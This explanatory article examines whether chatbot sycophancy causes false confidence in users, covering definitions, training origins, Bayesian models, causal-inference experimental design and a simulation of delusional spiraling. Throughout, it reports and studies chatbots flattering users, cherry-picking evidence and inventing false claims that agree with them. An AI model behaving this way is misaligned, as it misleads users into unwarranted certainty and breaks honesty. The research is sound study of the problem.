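# Does Chatbot Sycophancy Cause False Confidence? Models and Evidence of the Causal Link

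## Sycophancy, hallucination and how an answer changes a belief

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to give answers that agree with what the user already thinks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then produce a plausible continuation of whatever the user types. Researchers began to document sycophancy around 2022. It became a public concern in 2025, when newspapers reported on users who had become certain, over long conversations, that they had made discoveries when they had not. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that public debate often names sycophancy as a possible cause. But chatbots also state falsehoods, and these can mislead users even without agreeing with them, so testing whether sycophancy makes users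 confident of false things requires separating the two.

### What counts as sycophancy

The difference lies in a comparison. An answer is sycophantic so far as it depends on the view the user has expressed and leans towards that view. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, offer an everyday case: ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or ask whether they are getting shorter, and it will probably affirm either idea. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the average running time has stayed the same for twenty years, while the biggest hits have grown longer and animated films shorter. A chatbot could then reply in any of these ways:

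| Manner of reply | To a user who thinks films are getting longer | To a user who thinks films are getting shorter | True? | Depends on the user's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | The average has not changed | The average has not changed | Yes | No |
| Selective evidence | The biggest hits are longer than they were | Animated films are shorter than they were | Yes | Yes |
| Sycophantic hallucination | The average has risen by 20 minutes | The average has fallen by 20 minutes | No | Yes |
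| Hallucination without sycophancy | The average has risen by 20 minutes | The average has risen by 20 minutes | No | No |
| Validation | What a sharp observation | What a sharp observation | Makes no claim about films | Yes: it applauds opposite views |

A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, whether or not it suits the user. Selective evidence consists of true statements that the chatbot picks because they support the user's view. Validation is praise or agreement that adds no evidence about the question.

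The selective replies are true but still sycophantic, because the chatbot would have given each user the other fact if they had voiced the other opinion. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about flattery between people, which can work by exaggerating merits or passing over faults, without an outright lie. The chatbot that tells everyone films have gained twenty minutes is wrong but not sycophantic, even though the user who suspected this feels confirmed. Showing whether a chatbot is sycophantic therefore requires comparing its reply to one user with its reply to another who has a different view or none.

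In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed transcripts containing a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback from the user. They then replayed the same transcripts without the pushback and measured the difference in how often the model changed its verdict. The control matters because models also change their answers with no pushback; in part of the arithmetic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in up to 26% of replays. Across eleven models, the effect of pushback depended heavily on its wording, so a single sycophancy score for a model can hide large differences. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini shifted by 38 percentage points when the user asserted the opposite verdict with fair confidence, but by less than 5 when the user only raised a hedged doubt. Claude Opus 5 did not shift in either case.

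Other researchers define sycophancy differently. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only agreement where the context calls for correction, because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, include approval of the person. Under this definition, if a user confesses to doing something wrong, a reply that they did nothing wrong is sycophantic even though it contradicts them. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophancy. This disagreement affects how models are ranked, with Gemini rated the most sycophantic model in one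 published test and the least in another.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) also presents evidence that agreement and praise are separate inside the models. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A chatbot that can work out the right answer but repeats the 5 shows sycophantic agreement, and if it calls the user brilliant, it adds sycophantic praise. By altering a model's internal activations, the researchers could increase either behaviour while leaving the other nearly unchanged. A developer who trains away the compliments may therefore leave the agreement with errors intact. The distinction is important for studying belief because a compliment contains no information about the question the user is trying to answer.

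### Why chatbots lean towards agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with how developers train chatbots. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot to give replies that this model scores highly. If raters prefer replies that share their views, agreement raises the score, and the chatbot becomes more agreeable without anyone intending it.

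Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave this account early support in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants and found that a wrong suggestion from the user, even a tentative one, reduced accuracy by up to 27%. When the user asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

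More recent work suggests that human raters contribute less to sycophancy than previously thought. In three collections of human ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margins were often widest where the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal claims that an automated grader classed as invalid, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. The study did not train any model on these ratings, so it does not show how much training would magnify a modest preference. A chatbot that learns to agree with users who are right might well also agree with users who are wrong. The study also found a source of agreement unrelated to ratings. Placing a short profile of the user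 directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

Users' reactions to finished products also give developers a reason to tolerate sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people each worked with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time under conversational pressure, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Participants nevertheless rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. The versions instructed to flatter scored no better than the one with no special instructions, which already sided with the user 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

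Current models are still sycophantic. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight of them over five exchanges, in 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply. An instruction to prioritise accuracy cut the rate to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so these figures don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations. But an experiment on the effects of sycophancy needs a way to vary it, and these results show that changing a model's instructions can raise or lower it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports lower rates in more capable models, with a pooled 12% for the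 GPT family and 40% for Mistral's, so capability seems to help somewhat.

Hallucination has a different origin from sycophancy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. The accompanying paper of the same name (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to training and testing that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, much as an exam does. The user's opinion plays no part in this. Anthropic measured hallucination and sycophancy separately in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, which did markedly better on both than Sonnet 4.6.

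### How a report changes a belief

A probability can express how strongly someone believes a claim. A user with no idea whether films are getting longer gives that claim a probability of 50%. Odds are another way to express the same belief. They equal the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 60% to odds of 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and 99% to odds of 99.

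Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report favours a claim. It is the probability of receiving the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

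Suppose a chatbot picks a relevant fact at random and reports it truthfully, whatever the user thinks, and that such a fact supports the claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Chandra and colleagues chose these values, arbitrarily by their own account, for their simulated conversations. A supportive report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so it raises the user's odds from 1 to 1.5, or from 50% to 60%. If the next report is contrary, its ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds, which brings the user back to 50%.

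When reports are independent of one another, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two supportive reports in a row raise the user's probability to 69%, five to 88%, and eleven to 98.9%. A twelfth brings the odds to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is a probability of 99.2%. Each report is weak evidence, but together they justify near-certainty, provided that they come from the kind of source the user supposes.

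Now suppose the chatbot supports whatever the user says. If the user says that films are getting longer, the chatbot gives a supporting report whether or not the claim is true, so both probabilities are 1 and the real likelihood ratio is 1. Even twelve such reports should leave the user's belief at 50%. But a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial still gives each report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ends up 99.2% confident. This rise is false confidence, an increase in certainty that the evidence does not justify. It can happen even if every report is true, provided the chatbot has enough facts to choose from.

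Most chatbots agree less reliably than that. A chatbot that agrees automatically half the time, and otherwise reports a randomly chosen fact, will support the user's claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.7 if it is false. The true likelihood ratio is then about 1.14, and twelve supportive reports in a row justify 83% confidence in the claim. The user still becomes overconfident, but by a smaller amount.

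A chatbot whose reports are random, like coin tosses, also has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a trusting user misreads each report just as badly. But the reports support and oppose the claim equally often, so the user's mistaken increases and decreases in confidence tend to cancel. Only one conversation in 4,096 would produce twelve supportive reports in a row, though chance can still move some users' beliefs a long way. A sycophantic chatbot's errors accumulate because they all favour the view the user has just expressed.

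Batista and Griffiths proved a more general result. In their model, the probability that a user voices a hypothesis equals the user's confidence in it, and the chatbot responds with the kind of data that hypothesis predicts. A user who treats the data as independent evidence grows steadily more confident in one hypothesis, but the average confidence in each hypothesis across many such users does not change. If users start at 50%, half approach certainty that the claim is true and half that it is false, without learning anything about whether it is true. A study that averaged belief in the claim over everyone would therefore find no effect. A better measure is confidence in the false claim among the people who came to hold it, or certainty in whichever view a person started with.

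A user can finish a conversation 99% sure of something false without sycophancy being the cause. The chatbot may have invented a statistic that it would have given anyone, or cited true facts that happened to suggest the wrong conclusion. Sycophancy is to blame only if the same user would have ended less confident of the false claim had the chatbot not leaned towards agreement.

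## Defining the causal effect: what is changed and what is held fixed

No one can observe the same user having the same conversation with both a sycophantic chatbot and a non-sycophantic one, so researchers compare groups of users. If they assign users to the two chatbots at random, the groups will on average be alike in everything that came before the conversation. Each group's beliefs then roughly indicate what the other group's would have been with the other chatbot. Without random assignment, researchers have to argue that the groups were alike in every respect that matters.

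*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) defines the terms that make such a comparison precise. The treatment is whatever differs between the groups by design, which here is whether the chatbot's answers depend on the view the user has expressed. The outcome is what the researcher measures afterwards, such as the user's confidence in a false claim. The treatment changes a mediator, which in turn changes the outcome. A confounder influences both treatment and outcome, so it can make them rise together even if neither affects the other. For example, a user's existing conviction that films are getting longer may lead them to say so forcefully, which draws more agreement from the chatbot, and may also leave them more certain whatever the chatbot replies.

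### Three paths and a return arrow

In a causal diagram, an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B, at least on average. Here, arrows run from sycophancy to false claims, selective evidence and validation, and from each of these to the user's belief.

False claims and selected facts both look like evidence to the user. Praise does not, but it may make users more confident in their own judgement or more willing to believe the chatbot's next claim. The causal diagram also needs an arrow from ordinary hallucination to false claims, since sycophancy is not their only cause.

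The user's belief also affects her next message. In the models by Chandra and colleagues and by Batista and Griffiths, the more confident a user is of a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. If a sycophantic chatbot has nudged her towards a false claim, she voices that claim more often and gets more support for it. With an impartial chatbot, she still says what she thinks, but the reply doesn't depend on her opinion, so there is no feedback loop.

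Formal causal diagrams do not allow loops, so researchers draw each variable once per round. The belief after round one leads to the second message, which leads to the second reply and then to the belief after round two. An intermediate belief is therefore a mediator for earlier replies and a confounder for later ones. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes this complication for medical treatments that change over time.

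HIV treatment had the same structure. Rop, Maposa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* that before 2016, doctors started the drugs only once a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had fallen below a threshold. The drugs raised the count, and the count guided later treatment. Comparing only patients with equal counts removes part of the drugs' benefit, because the drugs work partly by raising the count. But if researchers ignore the counts, they confuse the effect of the drugs with the effect of being sicker, since sicker patients received the drugs.

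The same dilemma arises with chat logs. Adjusting for the user's confidence at message 50 removes any effect the first 49 replies had through that confidence, but not adjusting for it ignores that confident users may draw more agreement from the chatbot. Statistical techniques called g-methods were developed for such cases. One of them gives a user more weight the less likely the chatbot's actual replies were, given the conversation before each reply. This works only if the chatbot sometimes withheld agreement at every level of user confidence. If it always agreed with the most confident users, the logs contain no equally confident users who went without agreement to compare them with.

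Random assignment avoids the dilemma as long as the researcher compares chatbots rather than conversations. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll who each talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist soon steers the exchange towards civility, while the troll answers with insults and the hostility escalates. Anyone who then relates the incivility of each conversation to the person's later attitudes is partly comparing therapists with trolls. Agreement raises the same problem, since a user who asks open questions gives a sycophantic chatbot little to agree with. Random assignment identifies the effect of a rule for replying, including how users react to the replies and how the chatbot responds in turn.

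### Four chatbots

To separate the effects of sycophancy and falsehood, an experimenter needs four chatbots, one for each combination of the two. The percentages are invented and show the share of users who end up at least 99% sure of a false claim.

| | Answers do not depend on the user's view | Answers depend on the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Only true statements | Impartial chatbot: 2% | Factual sycophant: 10% |
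| Some false statements | Random hallucinator: 8% | Hallucinating sycophant: 30% |

Each pair of chatbots isolates something different:

| Contrast | What it measures | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophant minus impartial chatbot | Choosing true facts to suit the user | 8 points |
| Random hallucinator minus impartial chatbot | Falsehood without sycophancy | 6 points |
| Hallucinating sycophant minus random hallucinator | Sycophancy in a chatbot that also makes things up | 22 points |
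| Hallucinating sycophant minus factual sycophant | Falsehood in a chatbot that is already sycophantic | 20 points |
| Hallucinating sycophant minus impartial chatbot | Both changes at once | 28 points |

If sycophancy and falsehood worked separately, their effects would add up to 14 points (8 + 6). The combined effect here is 28, because invented facts do more damage when they all support what the user already thinks. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means that the size of sycophancy's effect depends on whether the chatbot is truthful or hallucinates.

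Chandra and colleagues simulated all four chatbots and found that naive users had more delusional spirals with sycophancy than without it, whether or not the chatbot could state falsehoods. The two hallucinating chatbots state falsehoods at similar but not identical rates. When the random hallucinator makes up a reply, it is false half the time. In the main set-up, a relevant fact supports the true claim 60% of the time, so a sycophantic reply that disregards the facts is false 60% of the time when the user voices the false claim and 40% of the time when she voices the true one. A user who is drifting towards the false claim therefore hears slightly more falsehoods from the sycophant than from the random hallucinator, and the sycophant's falsehoods all support the claim she voices.

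### Total effect and controlled direct effect

Let S be 1 if the chatbot is sycophantic and 0 if it is not, let F be the rate at which it states falsehoods, and let Y be the outcome. The total effect of sycophancy is the average difference in outcome when S changes and F takes whatever value follows:

total effect = average of [Y(S = 1) − Y(S = 0)]

The controlled direct effect is the average difference when S changes and the experimenter keeps F at a chosen value. With falsehood held at zero, it is:

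controlled direct effect = average of [Y(S = 1, F = 0) − Y(S = 0, F = 0)]

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect is the drug's effect when patients take aspirin as they normally would, while the controlled direct effect is its effect when everyone takes the same prescribed amount. The controlled direct effect can depend on that amount, because a drug that works only alongside aspirin has no effect in patients who take none. An experiment can estimate a controlled direct effect if it randomises both the treatment and the mediator, which the four chatbots make possible.

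In the invented example, suppose the non-sycophantic chatbot is impartial and making it sycophantic also leads it to invent facts. The total effect is then 28 points, and the controlled direct effect with falsehood held at zero is 8 points. The difference of 20 points is 71% of the total effect, so a developer who stopped the chatbot from stating falsehoods would remove 71% of the harm. Epidemiologists call this share the eliminated proportion. *Explaining biological differences between men and women by gendered mechanisms* uses it to estimate how much of the difference in biomarkers between the sexes would disappear if everyone were gendered in the same way.

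Most of the 20 points arise only because the falsehoods suit the user, and a chatbot that hallucinates at random adds just 6, so the 71% is not the share of the harm that falsehood alone causes. Real chatbots complicate the subtraction further because they also make mistakes when they are not being sycophantic, so the total effect compares two chatbots that both state some falsehoods. Igelström and colleagues warn that if treatment and mediator interact, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect no longer gives a quantity with a clear causal meaning.

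The controlled direct effect is still the right measure of whether sycophancy would make people falsely confident even if developers eliminated hallucination. But it does not separate the effect of selective evidence from the effect of validation, since a chatbot can cherry-pick facts and praise the user without saying anything false about the topic. To separate these effects, an experiment also has to vary praise while keeping the facts the same.

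### The comparison condition

Defining the effect of a sycophantic chatbot requires specifying what would have taken its place. Suppose users begin 60% confident of a false claim and are 55% confident after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how the effect changes with the comparison.

| Comparison condition | Final confidence there | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot |
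|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 60% | −5 points |
| Impartial chatbot | 45% | +10 points |
| Disagreeing chatbot | 35% | +20 points |
| Human adviser | 58% | −3 points |

All four effects are correct. This chatbot does some good compared with no advice, because even a slanted adviser can mention something the user had not considered. But only the comparison with an impartial chatbot isolates the effect of sycophancy, and by that comparison this chatbot does harm, because an impartial one would have given the user more of the evidence against the claim.

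*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a real experiment. 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on a series of decisions, then had no chat, a standard chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Compared with no chat, it still moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, but the more sycophantic version did so less. Making the chatbot more sycophantic therefore pushed people towards their initial leanings, even though talking to a sycophantic chatbot did not do so compared with no chat.

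Comparing an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one gives a large but ambiguous difference. The 20-point difference in the table combines a 10-point effect of the agreeing chatbot with a 10-point effect of the disagreeing one in the opposite direction. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this kind of issue with the study by Cheng and colleagues, which compared a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one and so could not show how either compares with deciding alone.

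A human adviser is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between a chatbot and a friend. But a difference in false confidence between people who consult a chatbot and people who consult a friend would be hard to attribute to sycophancy, because friends flatter too, and they also differ from chatbots in what they know, how much people trust them and when they are available.

Impartial chatbots are the most useful comparison and also the hardest to build, because ordinary models already lean towards agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) could not get a neutral chatbot just by leaving out the instruction to be sycophantic, so it passed each reply through the model a second time to remove validating language. An experiment that uses an unmodified chatbot as its neutral condition compares more sycophancy with less, and will probably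 understate the full effect of sycophancy.

### Certainty, accuracy and action

A measure of certainty alone cannot establish false confidence, because it does not show how sure people ought to be. Suppose a user answers ten factual questions, feels 70% sure on average and gets seven right. After consulting a chatbot, the user feels 90% sure and gets eight right. Accuracy has risen by 10 points but certainty by 20, so the user is now overconfident by 10 points. A study that measured only accuracy would report the improvement and miss the overconfidence. A rise in certainty does not always mean that people have become overconfident, since accuracy may rise too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers, the standard chatbot raised confidence by 0.14 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.12.

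Chandra and colleagues instead measure whether the user ever becomes at least 99% confident of the false claim. They treat this threshold as the point at which someone might act dangerously, for instance by cancelling a vaccination. Average belief can miss such cases. For example, 100 users might each give a false claim a probability of 18%. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, 10 are 99% sure of it and the other 90 have dropped to 9%. The average is still 18%, since (10 × 99 + 90 × 9) ÷ 100 = 18, but 10 users have now passed the threshold, even though most have moved closer to the truth.

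The result also depends on the threshold. Some actions need little confidence, such as paying for a second medical opinion. If people took that step at 15% confidence, the same change in beliefs would cut the number who acted from 100 to 10. A study should therefore set its threshold in advance, based on a particular decision.

Naveed and Fain found a case in which comparing average changes and comparing the share of people affected gave different results. Their participants discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of a chatbot. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. However, confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, compared with 3.6% for the version without special instructions. This evidence is tentative,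 because the test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Falls in confidence also didn't become steadily rarer as sycophancy increased, since they occurred in 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version. Because these policy questions have no agreed right answer, the study measured certainty rather than false confidence.

### The bundled treatment problem

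In simulations, researchers can make a chatbot sycophantic by changing one number. In experiments with people, they usually change the chatbot's instructions, which changes many things at once.

Naveed and Fain's four versions of the chatbot all scored between 53% and 54.3% on a general-knowledge test that included no user opinions, so the instructions had not made the model any less knowledgeable. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the most sycophantic version was right 8.7% of the time, and the version that put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time. So users who argue with these chatbots would see very different numbers of false statements. The instructions also changed the tone, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether users reacted to the agreement itself or to the way the chatbot expressed disagreement.

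The causal question determines whether a side effect of the instruction to agree matters. False claims that a chatbot makes in order to agree are part of the total effect of sycophancy, but an experiment on the controlled direct effect has to remove them. Warmth is harder to classify. A chatbot that is equally friendly to users whatever they think is not sycophantic, so any friendliness that the instruction adds distorts the result. In practice, though, warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that a model trained for warmth makes more errors and agrees more with its users.

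Sycophancy can also change how much information a chatbot gives. A chatbot that agrees at once may explain less and mention fewer exceptions, so its users may learn less. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that the internal components behind a model's deference to users also help it revise answers when it gets new information from any source. Reducing sycophancy could therefore also make a chatbot use less of what users correctly tell it, which would make it a poor stand-in for an impartial chatbot.

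Social scientists faced this problem before chatbots, in experiments that used texts as treatments. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) argues that nearly all such research depends on a simplified representation of the text, because people read whole passages rather than isolated features like "politeness" or "agreement". *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) gives the example of product reviews. Positive and negative reviews may cover different products as well as differ in sentiment, so the effect of showing someone a positive review is not the effect of positivity alone. Random assignment does not fix this, because it makes the readers comparable but not the texts.

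One remedy is to alter the feature more precisely. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this by changing a model's internal activations while it writes. They acknowledge that the change is rarely "surgical" and tends to disturb related features, so they also adjust statistically for the remaining differences between texts. But if the description of each text used in the adjustment is detailed enough, it reveals whether the text has the feature, and then no text with the feature has a comparable text without it. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove information about the feature from the descriptions first.

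Researchers can also choose the texts more carefully at the start, but *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) shows that this involves a trade-off. Replies taken straight from a chatbot are realistic, but those that agree with the user usually differ from the others in more than agreement. The effect of agreement is easier to isolate when the replies differ in nothing else, but the result may not apply to the replies people normally receive. Ben-Michael and Branson propose sampling from a large pool of generated texts so that those with and without the feature being studied are otherwise similar, while staying as close as possible to the texts of interest.

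In long conversations, the timing of agreement may also matter. Nakamura and Imai (2026) found in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* that the effect of a feature can depend on where it appears in a text. Agreement in a chatbot's first reply might likewise have a different effect from agreement after an hour of argument, even if both conversations contain the same amount of it. An experimenter can control the timing by writing the replies in advance, but the replies would then no longer respond to what the user says, which would remove the return arrow from belief to reply.

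## A simulated conversation between a rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

Simulations avoid the bundled treatment problem, and in February 2026 Chandra and colleagues used them to study how sycophancy could produce a delusional spiral. Their simulated user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule after every reply, and her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot is impartial. Praise doesn't affect her and she doesn't want either answer to be true, so she has none of the weaknesses that people usually blame for such spirals.

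### How the model works

The conversation concerns one yes-or-no fact about the world, H. In the paper's running example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. H = 1 is true in every simulation, but the user does not know this, and the chatbot need not know it either. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
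2. The chatbot privately looks up two pieces of evidence. Each one, independently of the other, supports the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false claim with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot replies with a statement about one of the two pieces of evidence. The statement may be false.
4. The user revises her belief and takes the new belief into the next round.

In step 3, the chatbot follows one of two rules. Under the impartial rule, it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic rule, it makes whichever statement would most increase the user's belief in the opinion she just expressed, whether or not the statement is true. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot uses the sycophantic rule for a given reply.

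The sycophantic chatbot plans only one reply ahead. It doesn't promote a view of its own, and if the user calls vaccines dangerous in one round and safe in the next, it supports her both times. Any lasting false belief must therefore come from the interaction between the two.

In step 4, the user judges how probable the reply would be if vaccines were dangerous and how probable it would be if they were safe. Her judgment depends on how she thinks the chatbot chooses its replies. The naive user assumes π is zero, so she treats every reply as a randomly chosen true fact. The "ideal Bayesian" of the paper's title therefore reasons correctly from a false premise. Chandra and colleagues also simulate an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic.

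A delusional spiral is a rise in the user's belief in the false claim over the conversation. It counts as catastrophic if her belief ever reaches the 99% threshold, even if she later changes her mind. In the main simulations, her belief starts at 50% and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They report that a stricter threshold, or a user who starts closer to the truth, lowers the rate of catastrophic spirals for every chatbot without changing how the chatbots compare.

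### One round in numbers

Suppose that in the first round the user happens to voice the false claim, writing that she has doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot looks up two of the day's headlines. One, about a new study that found no link between vaccines and autism, supports the claim that vaccines are safe. The other, about a child who had a severe allergic reaction after this year's flu shot, supports the claim that they are dangerous.

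An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either headline. As with the facts about films, the user gives each headline a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the claim it supports. Hearing about the allergic reaction raises her belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 60%, and hearing about the study lowers it to 40%.

A sycophantic chatbot will support her doubts. It can truthfully mention the allergic reaction or falsely claim that the study did find a link. Either statement would take her to 60%, and the sycophantic rule ranks them equally. But both headlines are reassuring 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and then the chatbot can please a user who has doubts only by inventing a worrying one.

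In the second round, a user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous has a 60% chance of saying so. An impartial chatbot would still give her an alarming headline only 40% of the time, but a fully sycophantic one would do so whenever she voiced the claim, or 60% of the time. An alarming headline raises her belief to 69%, and with it the chance that she voices the claim again.

The same rule can also lead her to the truth. If she had opened by saying that her parents always called vaccines dangerous but she was not so sure, the sycophantic chatbot would have mentioned the reassuring study or played down the child's reaction as a mildly sore arm. Her belief in the false claim would then have dropped to 40%.

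The paper's version of this example contains a slip. It gives the alarming version of each headline the value 1, but under its stated probabilities a 1 is more likely when vaccines are safe. The simulations are unaffected because they use only the probabilities. The example above instead sorts the headlines by the claim they support.

### What the simulations found

Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but they still occurred because chance sometimes produces a long run of misleading facts. They became more common as π rose. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. At π = 1, half of all users became at least 99% sure of the false claim, while the other half became just as sure of the truth. The paper plots ten conversations at π = 0.8, and they show the same split, with some users quickly learning that vaccines are safe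 and others moving steadily toward the false claim.

Chandra and colleagues then replaced the sycophantic chatbot with a random hallucinator. With probability π, it made up a reply by choosing at random among the four possible statements (either headline, with either content). Otherwise it was impartial. This chatbot also caused catastrophic spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every π above zero. They conclude that sycophancy causes delusional spiraling beyond what hallucination alone causes.

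The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* overstates this in its headline, because the paper reports simulations and proves no theorem. But the article does acknowledge that the model reduces complex beliefs to a single yes-or-no question and cannot show how often real users spiral.

### Where belief tips

The published parameters are enough to explain these results without running the simulation. Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5, so her belief depends only on the number of replies that supported the false claim minus the number that supported the true one. She is at 50% when this difference is zero and passes 99% when it reaches twelve.

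With an impartial chatbot, the tally rises by one with probability 0.4 and falls by one with probability 0.6. Each round therefore multiplies the odds by 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (2/3) = 1 on average, so the average odds across users stay at 1 however long they talk. A user at a tally of twelve has odds of about 130. If more than one user in 130 ever reached that tally, the average would exceed 1, so an impartial chatbot can mislead at most 0.8% of users to this degree. Within 100 rounds, the share is 0.7%.

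Sycophancy removes this protection. Let q be the user's current belief in the false claim. With probability 1 − π the reply is impartial and supports the false claim 40% of the time. With probability π the reply is sycophantic and supports whatever the user has voiced, which is the false claim with probability q. Altogether,

chance that the reply supports the false claim = 0.4(1 − π) + πq

When this chance is above one half, the tally tends to rise, and the user drifts towards the false claim. Rearranging gives the tipping point:

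q > 0.4 + 0.1/π

At π = 0.5 the tipping point is 60%, where the user's belief in the false claim is as likely to rise as to fall. She reaches it after a single misleading reply. A second takes her to 69%, and from then on most replies will support the claim because she voices it so often. At π = 0.2 the tipping point is 90%, so misleading replies must outnumber accurate ones by six before her belief tends to rise.

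Since q cannot exceed 1, a tipping point exists only if π is above 1/6. Below that rate, users drift towards the truth whatever they believe, but sycophancy still does harm by slowing their recovery from misleading replies. A user who is 90% sure of the false claim hears it supported 40% of the time by an impartial chatbot and 45% of the time by one with π = 0.1. A run of misleading replies is therefore more likely to take the user to 99%, which is why the simulations found an effect at π = 0.1. If the conversations continued for long enough, all of these users would return to the truth, whereas at π = 0.5 almost none of those who pass 99% would.

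The formula also explains why some users learn the truth faster with a sycophantic chatbot. A user who assigns the false claim a probability below 40% voices it less often than the facts support it, so a sycophantic reply is less likely to mislead her than an impartial one. Sycophancy amplifies the user's existing leaning, and in this model it harms her only if her belief in the false claim is above 40%, as it is for a user who starts at 50%.

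At π = 1, the opinion a user voices first prevails in about 74% of conversations, so Chandra and colleagues are nearly right that it determines which side she ends up on. The first reply raises her confidence in that side to 60%, but she still has a 40% chance of voicing the other side next, which would bring her back to 50%. Once one side leads by three replies, it has a 97% chance of prevailing, so most of the hundred rounds only make her more certain of a conclusion settled in the first few.

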